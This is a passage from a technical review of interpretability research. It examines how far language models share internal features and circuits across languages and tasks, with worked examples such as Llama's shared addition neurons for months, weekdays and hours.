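In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five small open models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and had them write out their reasoning in the language of the problem. For each model, they kept only the problems it had solved in all six languages with usable reasoning. They trained an SAE for each model and layer that describes every token with 128 active features. They then counted how many of the 128 were the same in two languages, comparing tokens at matching distances from the end of the reasoning.

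| Model | Features shared, across layers | Problems kept, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | 87–96% | 137 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 13–51% | 202 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 11–62% | 151 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 1–17% | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 4–6% | 60 |

The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain such a wide range. The two Qwen models followed nearly the same course, which suggests that architecture or training data matters more.

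The amount of sharing also does not predict which model is best in all six languages. Gemma shared far more than Qwen3-4B but solved fewer problems in every language. The two models that shared least also solved the fewest problems, but with only five models, differences in general mathematical ability could easily explain that.

Gemma's 90% is probably less impressive than it sounds. Bogdanov and Huang tested the shared features by copying their values from a run in one language into a run in another and measuring how much the model's next-token prediction changed. At the Gemma layer they checked, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature, where zero means no change). The features Gemma shares at that layer therefore carry little information about the particular problem. In the Qwen layers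 they checked, values from the same problem were less disruptive, as expected if the features represent the problem itself.

The most consistently shared features in four of the models support the same conclusion. Many were active on the full stop or colon at the end of an answer. Another was active on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English, "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish. These regularities are real and hold across languages, but they concern the layout of a solution more than the mathematics.

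In Qwen, sharing rose towards the late layers, whereas in Claude the late layers were specific to each language. The task may explain the difference. Every solution ended in a number, which looks the same in all six languages, so the late layers had fewer language-specific words to prepare.

Sharing also varies with what the features represent. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared the 100 features most strongly associated with slang in each of three languages. In one layer, 209 of the 250 distinct features appeared on only one language's list, 32 on two and 9 on all three. By chance, fewer than one feature would be expected on all three lists, so the overlap is real.

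*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) similarly measured how much languages overlap in the features that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Overlap was at most 0.096 in the early layers of three models and rose sharply in the middle layers. In Qwen, it reached 0.52 between Arabic and Russian for features linked to harm. English had the lowest overlap of any language in the late layers, at no more than 0.033 in Llama. A privileged language can therefore share few features with other languages, perhaps because a model trained on so much English text has room for features specific to English.

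*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a related split without using SAEs. The study used simple readouts trained to predict a problem's difficulty from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The best readouts came from late layers, around layer 30 on average, when the training and test problems were in the same language, and from the middle of the model, around layer 16, when the languages differed.

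### How a dictionary can create or hide overlap

Most of these results come from counting dictionary entries. Because an SAE is trained to keep few entries active, it can learn a dictionary that misrepresents how much two languages share.

One problem is feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into entries for commas, full stops and question marks, with no entry left for punctuation in general. If a translator replaces a comma with a full stop, the two texts seem to share no feature at that point. An SAE can also combine independent properties, with one entry for "red triangle" instead of separate entries for "red" and "triangle". Similarly, an entry for "large in French" would hide a shared feature for "large".

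A subtler problem is absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive whenever a more specific one can take its place. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Anything about India is also about Asia, so the SAE can use one active entry instead of two by having "India" cover both and activating "Asia" only for other Asian countries.

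Shi and colleagues review a derivation that shows why training favors this, and it applies directly to languages. Suppose a model represents "large" along a direction w₁ and adds a perpendicular direction w₂ when the text is in French, where both directions have length 1. The activations are w₁ for English and w₁ + w₂ for French. A faithful dictionary has one entry for each direction, so the French text activates two entries at strength 1. If the penalty is the sum of the active strengths, it is 2. An alternative dictionary contains w₁ and the combined direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2. With this dictionary, the French text activates only the combined entry, at strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the alternative.

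With the faithful dictionary, English activates the first entry and French activates both, so the measured overlap is 1/2. With the alternative, English and French activate different entries, so the measured overlap is zero, although the model still uses w₁ in both languages.

Researchers usually measure absorption with a spelling task. For example, they find the dictionary entry that marks words beginning with S, then look for such words where that entry is inactive and a different one has taken over its role. Shi and colleagues cite average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 on this task, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates for language features may differ.

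Dense features, which are active on nearly every input, distort the results in the opposite direction. Suppose two translations each activate 10 features and share 6, while two unrelated texts each activate 10 and share only 1. The overlaps are 6/14, or 0.43, and 1/19, or 0.05. Adding five features that are always active, and so unrelated to meaning, raises the overlap to 11/19, or 0.58, for the translations and to 6/24, or 0.25, for the unrelated texts. Gemma's high score in Bogdanov and Huang's study seems to be inflated in this way. Karne found much less overlap in a larger Gemma model, using dictionaries that activated only 10 to 20 features per token instead of 128, which leaves less room for general-purpose features.

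Bogdanov and Huang also showed that changing the dictionary alone can change the result. They trained a second set of SAEs with an added reward for using similar features whenever two activations came from the same problem. The language models stayed the same, but Phi's measured sharing rose from 1–17% to 9–39%. Copying the shared values between languages became less disruptive per feature in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 14 of the 37 Llama and Phi layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. So SAEs that described two languages more similarly often failed to identify parts that the model could exchange between them.

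Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered all the features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with a known list of features. None of the 200 attempts recovered the full list, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

These problems make it unwise to compare overlap scores from different dictionaries. They matter less for comparing translations with unrelated texts using a single dictionary, and even less for swaps that change the model's output as predicted.

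### Agreement in 29 languages

Attention heads are parts of the model itself, so studying them avoids the dictionary problem. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on six models from five families to find the heads that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks".

Their prompts asked for the conjugation of a verb and ended with a pronoun. For each head, they ran the prompt with one pronoun and replaced that head's output with its output from a run with another pronoun. Let Δ be how strongly the model prefers the second pronoun's verb form over the first's. The head's score is

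M = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt),

which is 0 if patching the head has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the preference. The scores of all the heads form a map of where agreement happens. Gidi and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the maps for different languages within the same model, ignoring whether each head helped or hindered.

Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the average correlation was 0.59. It was positive for every pair of grammatical persons tested, ranging from about 0.50 for "they" and "we" to 0.69 for "I" and singular "you". The individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

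Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't change the verb in these cases. A broader version of the score that also works for these languages gave clearly lower similarity between them and the conjugating languages. The split follows grammar more than language family, since Finnish and Turkish are on the conjugating side, while Swedish, a close relative of German, is not.

English is the most informative case because it changes the verb only in the third person singular. In all six models, the English map was more similar to those of conjugating languages when the prompt required that change than when it didn't. The language, its alphabet and its amount of training data were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The models seem to use the same circuit for two languages when both require the same operation. In controlled training experiments, recurrent networks likewise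 shared only the computations that their tasks had in common.

Heads in the same place could still have different functions, so Gidi and colleagues also examined what the important heads attended to. In conjugating languages, these heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. When the same head was important in two languages, it usually divided its attention in nearly the same way in both.

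The study also followed one model, BLOOM-1b7, from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps. Over that period, similarity between languages tended to increase. Separate circuits may have gradually merged, or the model may have had no proper agreement circuit early on and later built a shared one. A map of important heads isn't enough to tell which happened.

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy in a language reliably predicted how similar the circuits were. However, the prompts were artificial, and the researchers used only verbs that the model conjugated correctly, so the results cover only cases where the model got agreement right.

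*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that an intervention developed in one language worked better in another when the two languages had similar structures. Belonging to the same language family did not fully explain the pattern.

### Reusing English toxicity features

Anthropic took the shared features in Haiku to suggest that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The overlap measurements do not test this inference from sharing to transfer.

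*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, tests whether languages share features associated with toxic text. In each of 13 languages, the team took about 5,000 short texts, half of them toxic, and looked for SAE features that were active more often on the toxic texts than on the clean ones. The ten best features for different languages overlapped only partly. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and between European languages, and was somewhat greater in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

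The researchers then used a few English features as a detector, without any further training. A text counted as toxic if any of the features became active anywhere in it. They scored the detector with F1, which combines precision P (the fraction of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall R (the fraction of toxic texts that it flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On 1,000 held-out English texts, the best layer of each model scored above 0.90. Half of the texts were toxic, so a detector that flags everything would score 0.67, and the useful range starts there rather than at 0.

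The same English features also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better and was more consistent across languages. Here, the English features worked better in languages that shared more of them, and the success in Russian shows that a common alphabet isn't necessary. But the model learned nothing during the test. The English features were useful in Russian because the model had already learned to represent toxicity similarly in both languages, perhaps from a great deal of Russian text.

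### School mathematics in 15 languages

Comparing a model's skill across languages requires the same questions in each language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 templates for school mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, an English benchmark. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models, which gave matching versions in 15 languages, including English. Each template can generate many problems with different names and numbers, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published answer. The researchers tested open models from several families on 20 versions of each template per language, or 30,000 problems in total.

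They then estimated how much each factor affected the chance of a correct answer. Each effect is the change in log-odds when the factor increases by one standard deviation, and the last column shows how each would change an accuracy of 50%.

| Factor | Effect | Accuracy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | +1.77 | 85% |
| Amount of web text in the language | +0.77 | 68% |
| Structural distance from English | −0.25 | 44% |

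Letting a model reason before answering also helped, with an effect of 0.67. By these estimates, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

The amount of text in a language made a large difference to the models' results, which would not happen if the models had one mathematical mechanism that every language could reach equally well. This does not rule out a shared mechanism, because a model could have good mathematics but poor adapters for languages it has rarely seen. The gap between languages with much text and languages with little was smaller in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. Size did not detectably reduce the disadvantage of structurally distant languages.

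Understanding the question explained only part of the gap. Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether each solution used the right numbers from the problem, reached the right intermediate results and gave the right final answer. The effect of the amount of text grew from 0.32 to 0.45 to 0.77 across these three checks. Part of that growth is unavoidable, since a wrong number early on ruins the later steps. Formatting also affected the scores, because an answer that the scoring program could not find counted as wrong. Models put the answer in the requested form 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

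Information about the languages explained 92% of the differences in their average difficulty, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the language. Differences in how models share features between languages might explain some of the remaining variation, but the study did not examine the models' internal features.

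It also measured performance, whereas transfer is a change that training causes. A model that solves problems in Danish may have learned the mathematics from English text, Danish text or both. To find out which, researchers have to control the training text in each language.

### Facts that stay in one language

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the text, such as one about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with the two counts set independently.

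They then asked multiple-choice questions and fitted the accuracy in language A to the number of times a fact had appeared in each language:

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B.

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much seeing a fact in the other language helps, relative to seeing it in the language of the question. For a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9%, so a thousand appearances of a fact in the other language helped about as much as nine in the language of the question. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

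The bilingual model predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only the half of the data in one language. Some useful learning therefore transferred between the languages, though factual knowledge did not.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the second language with a copy of English that differed only in having its own tokens. Transfer was still absent, at an estimated −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, which the researchers read as essentially no sharing. Training on the same documents in both copies made no difference.

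This is strong evidence against the proposition that training merges similar patterns, because no two natural domains could be more alike than these. The model had learned the same structure twice, since a linear transformation could largely align the two sets of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network), but tokens for the same word did not have matching vectors. The theory of weight decay may explain why. It predicts that training will favour merging neurons only when their input weights are already similar, and separate tokens create no pressure for those weights to become similar.

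Gaber and colleagues then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of its embedding. Sharing 20% of the embedding raised the value of a fact in the other copy to only 8.6%, but sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could change, the value was 78.6%, and training moved some of the matching tokens apart.

Making the model's activations more similar across languages did not work nearly as well. When the researchers added a training penalty that pulled together the activations for English and Arabic passages with the same meaning, a fact in the other language was still worth only 2.5% as much as one in the language of the question. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens, raised this to 12.6%, which is fourteen times the original value but still low.

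These models are much smaller than Haiku, and Arabic and Russian share few tokens with English. Transfer might work better with French, which shares an alphabet and many words with English. Even so, the results show that Anthropic's inference from shared features to shared knowledge needs a direct test.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports more transfer by a different measure. An English model was trained further on Persian text, with the material about certain people and things removed. Its transfer score for facts about them was 39.9%, so it could use some, but not most, of its English knowledge in Persian. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave the same answer in two languages but had often stored the fact twice.

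Grammar seems to transfer between languages more easily. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained models on a first language whose sentences showed that grammatical rules depend on sentence structure, not just word order. The models then learned a second language from text that did not show which kind of rule applied. They still favoured the structural rule more often than chance. This held with four different first languages, even when the main part of the network was frozen. The effect nearly disappeared when the two languages had no tokens in common. With 1,000 shared tokens, it eventually reached the level seen with a fully shared vocabulary.

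## One addition mechanism used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Researchers can study sharing more closely in arithmetic than in translation, because they can calculate what every intermediate result should be. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model had to answer without writing out any steps.

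Llama's errors suggest that it doesn't add six months by moving six steps round a circle, even though language models, like the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text, tend to represent the months in one. On a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January. Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the questions where the count ran past December.

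The circle is also missing where the model would need it. The researchers found a circle of months at the word "August" throughout the network. But at the end of the prompt, where Llama produces its answer, they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, long after the model had combined August with six.

### From August to 14 to February

Llama instead converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Attention heads bring the two inputs to the end of the prompt. The six arrives by layer 15, and August apparently arrives in layer 18. The MLP block of layer 18 then adds them, and later layers convert the sum to a month.

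The addition also uses circles, but they are circles of numbers. On a circle of period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360° × n/T, so two numbers that differ by T have the same position. Llama represents a number by its positions on several such circles at once, and adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles on each circle. For 6 + 8, the three smallest circles give:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Angle of the sum |
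|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 288° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 144° |

All three positions fit 14, but together they only establish that the last digit is 4. Sums of 4, 24 and 34 would also fit, and 4, 14, 24 and 34 stand for April, February, December and October. Larger circles can separate these sums. A circle of period 20 puts 14 at position 14 but both 4 and 24 at position 4, and a circle of period 50 separates 14 from 34. Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 20, 50 and 100 in Llama, but for month questions the relevant activations lined up strongly only with circles of period 10 or less. How Llama distinguishes 14 from 24 is therefore less certain than how it arrives at the 4.

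The circles with short periods make the result more precise. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on a circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that write to the period-2 circle, probability shifted from the correct month to the months next to it.

Llama's MLP neurons are well suited to adding angles because each one multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Adding angles requires products, as in the identity

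cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

One neuron, for example, takes one reading that responds to hours divisible by five and another that responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each neuron for a given circle pushes the activations in a fixed direction by a varying amount. No neuron computes the whole sum, but their combined push points to roughly the right angle.

Researchers already knew that language models represent plain numbers in this way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposes that they add by rotating it like the hand of a clock. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number accordingly.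 Feucht and colleagues added evidence that Llama uses the same circles and neurons for questions that contain no sum.

### Copying sums from one task to another

The researchers first had to find where Llama keeps each quantity. For every task, they trained a small subspace, meaning a few directions in the activations, for the starting point, another for the offset and a third for the result. They then copied only the part of the activations that lay in the subspace from one prompt to another:

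h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ).

Here hₒ is the activation vector in the original prompt, h_c is the vector in the other prompt, and the columns of R are the directions of the subspace. If the subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset had the predicted effect in 93% to 99% of tests on months, weekdays and hours. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the result now worked in 85% to 98% of tests. The swapped subspaces had 8 to 16 of the 4,096 available dimensions. The researchers trained them separately for each task, so the method did not force the tasks to agree on layer 18. Plain sums showed the same pattern,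 but their two inputs were harder to separate, and swapping them worked in only 62% and 64% of tests.

Different mechanisms could still occupy the same layer, so the next test copied results from one task into another. If the tasks share a mechanism, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce February. On month questions, this worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly unaided. It worked at least 40% of the time on each of the month, weekday and hour tasks.

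Copying also worked in the reverse direction, from month questions to addition problems. Copying activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem led Llama to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8, and the copied activations never led it to output a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have March as their answer, but copying their activations produced different numbers. So at layer 18, Llama had computed the sum but had not yet converted it to a month.

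This test also showed that Llama sometimes computes the correct sum even when its answer is wrong. Twenty months after October is June, because 20 + 10 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. Llama gets this question wrong, but when the researchers copied its internal result into a plain addition problem, the output was 30. Across the month questions that Llama answered wrongly, 63% of the interventions produced the correct sum.

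In a third test, the researchers trained linear readouts, or probes, only on plain sums to predict the position of the result on each circle. They then used the probes' directions to move Llama's activations to the position of a different sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these edits moved probability to the intended answer for months, weekdays and hours. Directions fitted only to plain addition would probably not do this unless the tasks used a common code for the sum.

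### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's output in layer 18 fell within the subspace for the result. For a neuron that writes along the vector d, the score is

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖,

which is 1 if the neuron writes entirely within the subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. For plain addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, about 0.2% of the MLP block. The same threshold picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The neurons that months and weekdays did not need were the ones for the larger circles, as one would expect from their smaller sums.

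The researchers then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the block. The table shows Llama's accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 active in this block | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

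A very small set of neurons therefore accounts for most of this block's contribution to all four tasks, which is about as direct as evidence for sharing gets in a language model. But Llama can also reach answers without this mechanism. Without the 28 neurons, it still correctly answered about half of the hours questions and more than a third of the month questions, far more than expected by chance. The edits also left every other layer intact.

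*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to describing findings like this one as a single mechanism, because doing so hides several interacting parts. The neurons do form separate clusters, one for each circle, which solve small problems in parallel. But whether these clusters count as one mechanism or six matters less for the question of sharing than the fact that several tasks use the same clusters.

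### Gaps in the account

To steer the model, the researchers had to move activations to a new position on a circle and also enlarge the circle to ten times its natural size. Even then, the results varied by prompt. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". Later layers probably receive information about the answer that the circles at layer 18 don't contain. Goodfire itself calls the account compelling but incomplete for this reason.

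When the sum was copied from a month question, Llama gave a raised probability to 114 as well as 14, and 114 was sometimes the most likely answer. This makes sense because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months. If so, a month question supplies only part of the number representation that a plain sum normally contains, and the two tasks share only that part.

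Weekdays fit least well. When the researchers copied weekday results into plain sums, the outputs were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Yet the steering test worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The ablation results still tie the 28 neurons to weekday questions, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

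The neuron-level evidence comes from one model and covers only questions that count forwards. Other models may be organised differently, since Desai and Pendharkar (2026) found in *Artificial Unintelligence?* that separately identified circuits for tasks of this kind shared few neurons in a Qwen model.

Broader support for a shared representation of intervals comes from *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven models from four families using prompts that never stated the offset. A typical prompt mentions a conference between 13 January and 13 March, then has the model continue a sentence about an equally long period starting on 13 May. The model has to infer the two-month interval and add it to May. To isolate the interval, the researchers ran all combinations of the three months and extracted the part of the activations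 that depended jointly on the first two.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this part mattered most in layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the answer depended on a part that combined all three months, which agrees well with where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. The researchers then replaced the interval in month prompts with the matching interval from prompts about hours, and Llama did about as well as before. Transplanting the later part, which represents the answer, gave more variable results across models and domains. Arora and colleagues found a similar order of steps in the other models, but they didn't look for individual neurons, so their results don't show that those models have equivalents of Llama's 28 neurons.

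### Addition features in citations and tables

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses parts of its addition circuitry in texts that look much less like sums than questions about months do. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another computes the last digit. The second path includes a feature that Anthropic's researchers label "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any preceding digits. This feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

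The researchers searched ordinary text for other places where the feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observation periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the current one had begun at minute 6, and the model was about to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by a nearly constant amount each month.

The feature was also active in academic citations, just before the year of publication. For example, the journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. Volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which requires adding a 9 to a 6. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 = 18.

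Five recognisable features from the circuit for plain sums appeared in the circuit for this citation. They worked together with features specific to journals, some for journals founded around 1960 and others for journals founded in years ending in 0. These journal features supply a number that the text never states, as converting August to 8 does in Llama.

The model also has to use the result of a shared addition in the way the context requires. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 tend to make Haiku output 9. Other features, which detect that a multiplication follows, let later parts of the model use the 9 as an intermediate result, and Haiku correctly outputs 27.

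Haiku's addition looks more like a lookup table than Llama's does, since its features for the last digits each cover one combination. This table-like pattern may be partly a product of the method Anthropic used to find the features, which describes a feature as adding up its inputs and becoming active if the total is above zero. A feature's totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A neuron that multiplies two readings, as in Llama, has no such restriction.

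Either way, an entry in a lookup table can serve many domains. But the causal evidence is weaker than for Llama, because the replacement test covers a citation, while the examples from astronomical and business tables show only that the feature was active there.

### Errors before and after the sum

Under the usual numbering, a sum of 14 stands for February, Sunday or 14:00, depending on the question. The tasks share the addition, but each needs its own adapters, and the one that converts the sum back has to subtract 12, 7 or 24 until the result falls within one cycle. Feucht and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of subtractions:

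| Task | No subtraction | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Llama was 97% correct on plain addition with sums of up to 200, so the size of the sums is not the problem. Llama also has no reliable general method for remainders that the conversions could share. When the researchers asked it directly for (a + b) mod 7, 12 or 24 over the same range of sums, it did worse than on the calendar and clock questions.

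These numbers suggest that better addition could raise Llama's accuracy on month questions from 65% to about 78% at most. Llama answered 35% of the questions wrongly. If 63% of those wrong answers followed a correct sum, perfect addition could fix at most the other 37%, which is about 13% of all questions. The true limit is probably lower. Across all month questions, copying the result into a plain sum also recovered the correct number only somewhat more than 60% of the time, so some of the apparent addition errors are likely to be failures of the test. Training on plain sums could therefore leave most of Llama's month errors in place, even though both tasks use the same neurons.

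Wording can affect accuracy as much as the subtraction does. With the standard question, Llama got 81% of month problems right for offsets of up to a year. Accuracy fell to 19% when the question was in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The months and offsets were the same, so the drop presumably comes from working out what to add or from producing the answer, although the researchers didn't trace these errors.

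There is better evidence about where models fail on word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons in the later layers that the models used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

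It isn't surprising that the copied activations help, since they already reflect the right calculation. But the repair does show that the later layers could have produced the right answer if the shared neurons had supplied the right values. These failures must therefore have arisen in the shared neurons or, more plausibly, before them, when the model extracted the numbers and the operation from the text. Many of Llama's month errors arise later, after the model has computed the sum, and sharing the addition mechanism prevents neither kind of error.

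de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, examined the input side in 13 models from six families. They wrote the same additions and subtractions in numerals and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87% for numerals, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. In each model, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to solving problems in numerals, and measured how much each problem in words relied on them.

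A model almost always got the problem wrong when it made little use of the shared neurons. It was more likely to be right when it used them more, but the outcome was also harder to predict. These neurons therefore seem nearly necessary for solving these problems in words, but far from sufficient.

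## Circuit overlap and shared function can come apart

The evidence that Llama has a shared addition mechanism came from tests of what particular neurons do. An easier approach is to find a circuit for each of two tasks and count the parts they have in common. But this count can mislead, because two circuits may perform the same computation with few common parts, or share many parts only because almost every task needs them.

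### Two tasks and 25 common heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In indirect object identification, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then says Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model must name Matthew as the recipient. In Colored Objects, the text lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them.

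In the first task, some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads away from that name, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In Colored Objects, similar heads detect the repeated object, three other heads signal which object the question is about, and mover heads copy a colour. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of these belong to both, an overlap of 0.78.

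GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always picked one of the three listed colours, so guessing would give about 33%. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. The researchers intervened on three inhibition heads and a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. When they forced these four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

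The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make this edit, so it gave the model information it had failed to work out. Editing the fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% simply by making the wrong answers less likely. Editing only the inhibition heads is more informative, because accuracy rose to 81.5% and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the first task. The link between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks, although the model uses it poorly in one. Yet the four edited heads were among the seven counted as not shared when overlap was measured.

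Circuits for two other tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital, shared only 17% to 25% of their parts with these circuits, compared with the 0.78 overlap between the original two. The overlap also depended on model size. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of the original tasks, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Yet four of XL's top ten heads for the name task acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can perform the same function, so the overlap can disappear while the method stays much the same.

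### Moving a shift from one circuit to another

Desai and Pendharkar tested whether circuits that share few parts can supply each other's computations. They used nine families of items that run in a cycle: letters, chess files, clock positions, compass bearings, digits, months, musical notes, seasons and weekdays. Each question asked for the item one or two steps forwards or backwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the families except compass bearings and seasons passed the tests for accuracy and for a circular arrangement in the activations.

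For each family, the researchers searched a single MLP block for a small group of neurons that preserved most of the block's contribution to the right answer. The median overlap between these groups was 0.122.

Suppose the model has to name the day two days after Wednesday. The researchers switch off the neurons they found for months, then fill in the values that those neurons have when the model answers a month question with the same shift. The month question also starts from about the same point in its cycle, which for Wednesday means April. Let M be the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. M_f is this margin in the full model, M_a the margin with the neurons switched off, and M_p the margin after the transplant. Like the earlier score for verb-agreement heads, the restoration score measures the share of the damage that the transplant repairs:

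R = (M_p − M_a) / (M_f − M_a).

Say the margin is 4 in the full model and 1 with the neurons off. If values from "two months after April" raise it to 3.4, R is 2.4/3, or 0.8. If values from "one month before April" raise it only to 1.45, R is 0.15.

The difference in this invented example, 0.65, is close to the real average. Across 42 ordered pairs of families, donors with the same shift restored 0.651 more than donors with a different shift, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.474 to 0.838. Two steps are 103 degrees on a circle of seven days but 60 degrees on a circle of twelve months, so the transplanted values probably represent a number of steps rather than a fixed angle.

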